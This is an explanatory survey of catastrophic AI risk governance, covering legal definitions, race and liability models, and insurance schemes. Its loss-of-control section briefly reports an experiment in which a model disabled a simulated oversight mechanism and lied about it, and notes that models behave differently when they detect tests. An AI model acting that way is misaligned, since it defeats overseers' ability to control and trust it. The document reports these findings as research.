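# Governing catastrophic AI risk: institutions, policy instruments and the dispute over priorities

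## What catastrophic AI risk is and what can be used to govern it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic loss. Its most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Governing catastrophic risk means deciding who may build dangerous systems, who checks them, who pays for harm and who can order a halt. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them.

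Worries about machines outside human control go back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, but the subject reached mainstream politics only in 2023. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement named no institution or policy, but *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in its final form in *Science* in May 2024, set out a plan that combined technical research with governance. It built on several years of research on how to govern advanced AI. Many scholars dispute this focus on catastrophic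 risk and argue that regulators should give priority to present harms such as discrimination, fraud and surveillance.

### How laws define catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and requires frontier developers to publish safety information, defines catastrophic risk by its outcome. Under the enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's handling of a frontier model must contribute materially to the harm. The model must also have done one of the following:

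- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

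These conditions make the definition narrower than its numerical thresholds alone would. A model that helped thieves steal $1 billion through a hundred thousand small frauds would probably fall outside it, since no single incident would reach the threshold. A cyberattack that a human hacker directed step by step also seems to fall outside it, because the clause on cyberattacks requires the absence of human oversight. The definition still covers everything from 51 serious injuries to the death of everyone alive, a difference of about eight orders of magnitude in the number of people harmed. California sets a lower threshold for incident reports, where loss of control over a frontier model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes any death or bodily injury.

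New York's RAISE Act originally covered "critical harms" that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did at least $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The later amendment, in the bill text from the New York State Senate, lowered the number to more than 50 people and adopted California's wording. Illinois followed in 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called "virtually identical" to the other two. The move from 100 to 50 looks like an effort to harmonise state laws, and neither figure is an estimate of where the danger begins.

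The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Discrimination by a very widely used model could therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe even if nobody had died, though it could not count as a catastrophic risk in California.

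The EU treats a model as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record, a standard that rises as the best models improve. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). California sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

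Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computation when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. EU and California law both allow for this to some degree. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it must amend the thresholds when technical change requires it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to revise the definitions of frontier models and developers, but this review does not cover the law's harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

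### Routes to catastrophe

Misuse is the route closest to present experience. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is hard to assess how much the need for materials still holds would-be attackers back.

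Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot readily be stopped. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and lists three things that would have to coincide: a system able to undermine control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The propensity can arise without malice on anyone's part. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another, a model instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Using evidence published before December 2025, the report concluded that the systems of that time lacked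 the capabilities for loss of control in the strict sense. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some consider it implausible.

A catastrophe could also happen while AI systems work exactly as their owners wish. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues warned that a few powerful actors could use AI to entrench inequality, automate warfare, and manipulate and monitor whole populations. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the AI policy publication Transformer, Bengio complained that the media and the public pay too little attention to the use of AI to create monopolies or to help politicians tighten their hold on power against opponents.

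Institutions can erode gradually without an attacker or a would-be autocrat. As AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armed forces may have to hand decisions to them and reduce human checking to avoid losing to competitors that do. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. The end result is that society's critical functions run without effective human supervision, without anyone having chosen this.

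SB 53 covers misuse and loss of control fairly well. It barely covers the concentration of power or gradual erosion, which may involve no single measurable incident and may come largely from lawful conduct. The European definition could in principle cover both, because it refers to society as a whole.

### Why technical research is not enough

Suppose a laboratory found a reliable way to keep an advanced AI system acting as its operators intend. The method would offer little protection if firms could choose not to use it, if outsiders could not check whether a firm had used it, or if a rival skipped it and pulled ahead. All three are likely under present arrangements.

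A firm that invests in safety bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people outside it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues give the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. A developer that delays a release for further testing also risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. States that regard AI as economically and strategically important face the same competitive pressure. A firm that dislikes strict rules in one country may also be able to move to another.

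Outsiders have difficulty checking AI systems because developers hold most of the relevant knowledge. Developers know which data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and they disclose only part of this, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Independent scientists cannot easily repeat the work because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If the trend since 2020 continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

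In *Science*, Bengio and 24 colleagues, including economists, legal scholars and computer scientists, called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety at the time. But they did not expect funding to be enough, because without rules, companies, militaries and governments may cut corners to gain an edge and leave society with the consequences. They added that if making AI safe remains too difficult, only "extreme governance measures" could prevent corner-cutting, which implies that disappointing results in safety research increase the need for institutions.

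Regulators also depend on tests, because they can enforce only what somebody can measure. The available tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they cannot reliably show that it lacks one. By the end of 2025 the tests had become harder to trust, because models often distinguished a test from real use and could behave differently in each.

Practice has changed since the *Science* paper, but less than the paper recommended. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and the safeguards it will apply. A few jurisdictions also began to turn such practices into legal duties that year. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues finds limited evidence that these practices reduce real-world risk. It also finds no established way for others to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk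 is acceptable.

### Disciplines and instruments

Governing catastrophic AI risk draws on several disciplines. Economists explain why firms underinvest in preventing harms that others suffer, and what prices or penalties might correct this. Lawyers work out who owes a duty to whom, who must prove what, and which court or agency can act. Safety engineers develop methods for tracing how a complex system could fail and for arguing, with evidence, that it will not. Organisation theorists study why accidents happen in institutions with good rules, and how inspectors come to depend on the people they inspect. Scholars of international relations ask when rival states keep agreements and how each can detect cheating by the other. Political theorists ask who has the right to impose a risk on everyone, or to forbid one, and who should restrain the regulator.

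The *Science* paper combines most of the instruments in the table below and does not rely on any one of them. The last column gives a condition that each instrument needs to have much effect.

| Instrument | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A court orders the developer to pay for harm; under strict liability, even if it was careful | A defendant who can afford the damages |
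| Insurance | An insurer covers losses for a premium and can charge riskier firms more | Enough data to price the risk |
| Licensing | A developer may not train or release a model until a regulator approves | A regulator with the expertise to refuse |
| Safety case | The developer presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Tests that can support the argument |
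| Third-party audit | A body outside the developer's control examines its claims or conduct | Deep access to models and staff |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell an authority about serious failures and near misses | Developers who notice failures and admit them |
| Whistleblower protection | The law shields employees who disclose dangers | Employees who know where to turn |
| If-then commitments | A developer promises specific safeguards if a model shows specific dangerous capabilities | A developer that keeps its word under pressure |
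| International bodies | States share findings, set common standards or inspect one another | Consent from the states that matter most |
| Verified limits | States cap or halt some AI development and check that others comply | A means of detecting hidden development |

Licensing and safety cases apply before harm occurs, while liability applies afterwards and deters developers through the prospect of paying damages. That prospect is a weak deterrent against harms so large that no company could pay for them, or that no court would survive to hear the case. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues therefore wanted liability alongside prior assessment. For exceptionally capable systems, they also wanted governments to be ready to license development, stop it in response to worrying capabilities, and require security strong enough to keep out state-level hackers.

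### The evidence problem

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so every claim that some institution would prevent one rests on indirect evidence. An aviation regulator can count crashes before and after a new rule. But if a country audited its frontier developers for ten years and no disaster followed, the record would not show whether the audits had worked, the danger had never existed, or the country had been lucky.

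Each substitute has a weakness. Economic theory can show the direction of an incentive's effect, but seldom its size. Comparisons with aviation, medicine or nuclear power draw on real accident records, but they are useful only if AI resembles those industries. Bengio and colleagues themselves list ways in which it may not: AI systems could act autonomously, behave adversarially, improve explosively and do irreversible damage. Engineers can test whether a monitoring device works, but not whether a government will agree to install it. Surveys and simulation exercises record what people believe or do when little is at stake. Records of compliance with company promises and new laws don't establish whether those measures improve safety. Small incidents show how institutions respond to minor harm, but their response to a catastrophe may differ.

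Policymakers who wait for better evidence may leave society exposed, while those who act early may entrench useless or harmful rules. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". The *Preliminary Report* that the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released in July 2026 similarly warns that conclusive evidence may arrive only when it is too late to act on it.

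The *Science* paper proposes managing the dilemma with policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how far AI will progress could support the same law, since those who expect little progress would expect the strict rules never to apply. Safety cases have a similar appeal, because it is easier to show that a system is safe when it cannot do much. Both ideas depend heavily on measurement, however. If a test misses a capability, the policy it should trigger will not take effect, so Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want large safety margins wherever a decision assumes that a model has not crossed a red line.

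## Economic and legal theory: competition, liability and insurance

Economists study the competitive pressure on frontier developers with models in which they can vary the number of rivals, what each one knows and what each stands to lose. Legal scholars ask how much a court or an insurer would have to charge a careless developer to give it a financial reason to take care. Both groups reason from assumptions that no AI catastrophe has yet tested, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusions.

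### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

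A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI first, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability μ is small, a team can easily win by skimping on precautions, but as μ grows, skill matters more and skimping helps less.

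The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ.
- If it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is more dangerous by ε. The cost is ε/n.

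Setting the gain equal to the cost gives s = μ/(en), with complete safety once μ reaches en. Below that, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). More rivals raise this probability because each team is less likely to win, so its own corner-cutting is less likely to matter, while the advantage from cutting corners stays the same.

The result depends on what the teams know about capability. If each team knows only its own, strong teams take more precautions and weak ones take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader sets its safety at that gap divided by e (or at 1, if the gap exceeds e), which is just low enough to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake by taking more risk. A leader with a close rival therefore takes very few precautions. The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when e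 = 1 and μ = 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the five-team risk under full information from 67% to 45%. But more teams and more information do not always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. When skill and enmity both matter little, full information can be safer than private information.

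The model's results depend largely on several assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Teams choose once and cannot react to one another. Only the winner's precautions matter, and each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit. Later authors have relaxed most of these assumptions.

### Luck, reaction and market structure

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) limits the race to two states and adds luck. A state with performance k₁ beats a rival with performance k₂ with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of half a point wins 62% of the time if m = 1 and 99% of the time if m = 10. Learning about a rival can make the race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less if they find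 they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. The first effect is larger in most races, so public information is usually safer than private information. The original warning about information holds only in highly decisive races.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, is one of their examples of a race driven by ignorance. The United States did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

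Information helps for a different reason if firms can respond to what they see. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance a technology until each stops for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. A firm gains from continuing as long as the growth rate of its profit exceeds the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time. Once the hazard is higher, each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too. If each sees the other's decision immediately and both know that the other is rational, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and follow. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, the model also has equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Both firms also race until disaster when trust is low, meaning that each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop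 whatever happens. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm for a while, because a firm then loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, studies pauses that firms can reverse. In its model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, expressed as a fraction of the fastest speed of AI development, and danger arises only when capabilities get ahead of safety research. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate α − β, where α is the boost from a firm's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. Profits grow at only g(α − β) if both keep pace with safety research. Pacing together therefore beats racing together only if the effective hazard of racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If profits grow 20% a year at full speed and safety research moves half as fast as development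 could, that threshold is a hazard of 10% a year. Firms race when the hazard is low and keep pace with safety research out of self-interest alone when it is high. In between, either outcome can persist. Hidden internal models make restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out.

The model offers only some reassurance that profit-seeking firms would hold back without a regulator, because its firms know the hazard and, as the introduction explained, nobody can reliably measure it for AI. Firms that wrongly believed the risk was small would race just as the low-hazard firms do. The threshold is also based only on the profits that a disaster would destroy, and a 10% annual chance of ruining everyone else as well would be far too high for the public.

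In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Restricting resources does not always help, because in a market with few firms, more resources can go into safety as well as speed.

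Competition can also delay deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release products too early, but that firms may instead wait while their rivals experiment. The outcome depends on how much a latecomer can learn and how much of the market it loses by waiting.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to put numbers on the race. The model compares what a month's delay saves in hazard with what it costs a laboratory. Under a rule that binds all N laboratories, delay is worthwhile if each month saves more than the discount rate r. A laboratory acting alone wants a saving of at least

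Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the market and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is larger than r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second is the prize it hopes to take from the others. With three laboratories, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. The three laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. A milder rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would leave it at 47%.

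These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore cannot confirm that the contest for the market drives real companies. It is more useful for assessing policy. In the model, a rule that raised every laboratory's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power would reduce the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories would respond by racing faster. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

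Gan also finds that if all laboratories published every capability finding immediately, the race would slow to the coordinated pace, since no laboratory could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely, and their findings reach foreign rivals too. Gan is less hopeful about unilateral restraint than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, when one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would under a common rule. Slight restraint by one laboratory can even make its rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what else a laboratory has at stake.

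Limited experimental evidence suggests that competition itself changes behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe steps in a race, and each unsafe step raised the risk of a setback. Fear of falling behind, early habits and the opponent's conduct shaped their choices, and risk appetite alone did not explain the results. Since the setback fell on the player who took the risk, the experiment does not test how people treat a danger they share with everyone.

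### How much to spend and how fast to adopt

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) approached the problem from society's side. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Jones uses this example to show that societies do pay on such a scale, without claiming that the amount was right.

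In the model, one representative person divides income between consumption and reducing an existential risk that strikes, if at all, at the end of a single period. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life).

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious values are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 years' worth of consumption for the value of life. Their product is 1.8%, which would justify spending a little under 2% of GDP. The fuller version of the model gives much larger figures. Its baseline assumes that the risk over ten years is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP in every year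 of the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. The average optimum was above 8% across many simulations, which varied the risk from 0 to 2% and the other assumptions widely. These estimates all exclude the welfare of future generations.

The weak point is the effectiveness of the spending, which nobody has measured. By Jones's formula, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero if a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion headed *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), suggested from experience that a sudden $100 billion a year might not buy much safety, because many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. The model also assumes a single decision-maker, whereas real countries share the benefit of one another's spending,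 and each can hope that the others will pay. In favor of spending more, the assumed starting risk of 1% is well below what many AI researchers give when asked.

Even with these doubts, Jones's calculation implies that a 1% risk to people now alive is enough for large spending to be potentially worthwhile, if it effectively reduces that risk. This makes it hard to sustain the common objection that the case for such spending depends on caring about trillions of future people or believing that doom is likely.

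Society can also adopt a technology more slowly while it finds out how dangerous it is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many sectors can switch to a new technology that raises productivity but may cause serious damage. Society learns about the danger over time, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Jones summarises the result as showing that it can be best to delay adoption if the harm is irreversible. Adoption should start slowly and speed up if no evidence of danger appears. If the damage would grow in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage.

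To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a technology would bring benefits of $100 billion a year for ten years but has a 10% chance of also doing $5 trillion of irreversible damage. Adopting it now is worth $500 billion on average ($1 trillion of benefits minus $500 billion of expected damage), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if waiting one year would reveal whether it is harmful, waiting is worth $810 billion (a 90% chance of nine years of benefits). If society could instead withdraw a harmful version after a year, having suffered only $500 billion of damage, adopting at once would be worth $860 billion, which is more than waiting is worth.

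The argument for delay therefore depends on the harm being irreversible and on people being able to learn about the danger while they wait. If they can learn about it only by using the technology, waiting achieves little. Jones also notes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth may be best because it would shorten a "time of perils" in which humanity is advanced enough to be in danger but too poor to spend enough on protection.

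### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Developers would have a reason to slow down if they had to pay for the harm a disaster would cause everyone else. *The Suicide Region* (2025) presents a model in which the race between developers stops only if companies themselves bear the cost of ruin, and waiting becomes worthwhile again once their private liability exceeds a critical level. Courts can impose liability that large only on someone able to pay it.

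The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person or firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could order. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has an AI system with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. A $2 billion precaution that halves the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion and the company's by only $0.25 billion. A company that considers only its own costs would decline the precaution, even though it would bring society a net gain of $3 billion.

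A larger possible harm, such as $100 trillion or the end of humanity, would not change the company's decision. The precaution would still save it only $0.25 billion, because its loss stops at $50 billion. It would buy the precaution only if it had at least $400 billion to lose. Shavell pointed out that a judgment-proof firm also engages too much in the risky activity itself and has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would pay for losses it would otherwise never have to cover.

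The example leaves out reasons managers might be more careful than the arithmetic suggests, including their reputations, the fear of prison and their own exposure to the disaster. It also leaves out the effect of competition, since a company that expects a careless rival to cause the disaster anyway has even less to gain from its own precaution.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays even if it took such care. Strict liability has clear advantages when the company can pay in full. The court need not decide what reasonable care would have been. Because the company pays however careful it was, it also has a reason to look for precautions that a judge would not think of and to consider whether the activity is worth its risks at all.

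Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category in which American law has long placed blasting with explosives. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice, escape a finding of negligence and still impose a large risk on the public.

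For a judgment-proof company, however, strict liability can give a weaker incentive than negligence, because in Shavell's analysis a careful defendant in a negligence case pays nothing. If courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would remove the $50 billion company's whole expected liability of $0.5 billion under negligence. Under strict liability it would save the company only $0.25 billion, since half the risk would remain and the company would still have to pay for it. Neither saving would justify spending $2 billion on the precaution. But if the precaution cost $0.4 billion, the company would take it under negligence and decline it under strict liability. This advantage of negligence depends on judges knowing which precautions to require, and Weil doubts they can know this for frontier models.

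Both rules require the victim to prove that the defendant's system caused the harm. That would be hard after an AI accident because the model may be opaque and several firms may have trained, adapted and deployed it. If victims could prove causation only half the time, the company's expected liability would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion, and its saving from the precaution would also halve.

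*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes European lawmakers' attempts to help claimants. They revised the Product Liability Directive, and the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive because it recognised the disadvantages claimants face, but the EU never adopted it. One remedy scholars favour is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes in certain circumstances that the system was defective unless the developer shows otherwise. This shifts the burden of uncertainty to the party with the better information, but it does not help anyone who cannot identify the developer or bring it before a court.

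National borders make liability harder to assign and enforce. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company is a plausible defendant, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. When ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to a foreign bribery scandal, he considered suing OpenAI for defamation, and even that small case raised questions about which courts had jurisdiction and whose law applied. After a catastrophe, victims in dozens of countries would compete for the assets of one bankrupt firm. Tran finds usable principles, including pooled funds and strict liability, in schemes such as vaccine compensation funds and the international conventions on nuclear liability. However, states engaged in an AI arms race have little reason to agree on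 a common scheme, and Tran does not propose a specific one.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Some AI catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for, so Weil proposes collecting damages earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been catastrophic. The developer would pay for the actual damage, plus punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable harm it risked. Punitive damages ordinarily punish malice or recklessness, but Weil's would require neither, because their purpose is to make the developer's expected payments equal the expected harm.

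In the running example, the company's expected liability is $9.5 billion less than the expected harm. Suppose the flaw that creates the 1% risk of catastrophe also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident, with $100 million of damage, that the company survives. Punitive damages of $47.5 billion ($9.5 billion ÷ 0.2) after the smaller accident would close the gap. A precaution that halved both risks would then save the company about $5 billion in expected liability, so it would be willing to pay $2 billion for it.

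The calculation works only if near misses are common. If the smaller accident had a 5% chance of happening, the award would have to be $190 billion, which the company could not pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Some catastrophes may not be preceded by a smaller accident. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of an event that never happened, from opposing experts' figures that differ many times over.

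American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and the award in the example is 475 times the compensation. A company that would owe $47.5 billion if a near miss became known would also have a very strong reason to hide it, which would undermine incident reporting. Weil's proposal may therefore need a duty to report, with penalties for concealment, to work as intended.

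### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

An insurer has a reason to act before any harm occurs. If the law required the company to insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion, or $5 billion with the precaution. Spending $2 billion on the precaution would therefore save the company $5 billion in premiums, and its interest would match society's. An insurer could also inspect the company, require certain safeguards and refuse cover if it was not satisfied. Weil supports compulsory cover alongside strict liability for this reason.

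No private insurer could pay $1 trillion. Even a smaller compulsory policy would have to be very large: in the example, the company would need about $350 billion of cover on top of its own assets before the precaution paid for itself. The premium must also depend on the company's conduct. If the insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it charges both the same, and insurance then weakens the reason to be careful.

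Insurers normally set premiums from records of past claims. Tran places AI risks on a scale by their complexity and how quickly someone must respond. Private cover is appearing for AI risks with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and major insurers are piloting policies for financial losses from chatbot errors. Other insurers are pulling back, and the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies excluding AI liabilities. Neither trend is much of a guide to insuring against catastrophe. An insurer that covers errors by customer-service chatbots takes on many small, mostly independent risks, whereas one faulty frontier model could harm millions of policyholders on the same day.

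Nuclear power once presented insurers with a similar problem, since a reactor accident could be enormous and the industry had almost no record of losses. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now works in layers:

- Each plant operator buys the private insurance available, currently $500 million for each site.
- If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a small surcharge, wherever the accident happened.
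- Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion. Beyond that the industry's liability ends, and Congress has promised to decide what further compensation is needed.

The insurance covers whoever is legally liable, so victims do not have to work out which supplier or contractor was at fault. In the most serious accidents, operators give up most of their legal defences, which comes close to strict liability. The pooled second layer also gives each company a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. The worst accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million and never reached that layer. The arrangement has paid victims of a moderate accident but has not been tested by a very large one.

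The cap is the most controversial part. A $16 billion limit on liability would reduce the value of the precaution to the $50 billion AI company from $0.25 billion to $0.08 billion, giving it less reason to be careful than with no scheme at all. In effect, the public provides free insurance for everything above the limit. Economists disagree about how much this has been worth to the nuclear industry. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates differ largely because of different views of how likely a very large accident is, which is even more uncertain for AI.

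Cristian Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that developers of frontier AI models should carry strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done so. The liability would be exclusive, so victims would have one defendant to pursue, and limited, so insurers would know the most they could lose. Developers would have to insure against it. Premiums would give developers some reason to be careful, but insurers with little loss data and a great deal at stake would also have to model how accidents could happen, monitor their customers, advise them on prevention and press governments for stricter rules, as they have in the nuclear industry. Trout presents this as an aid to regulation, not a substitute for it.

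This answers part of the objection about missing data, because an insurer can study how a system fails without waiting for claims. But engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands frontier models. The nuclear pool also draws on more than 90 reactors, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. If six of them promised $5 billion each, the pool would hold $30 billion, or 3% of the harm in the example. Exclusive liability also has a drawback, since businesses that deploy a model are not liable for using it carelessly.

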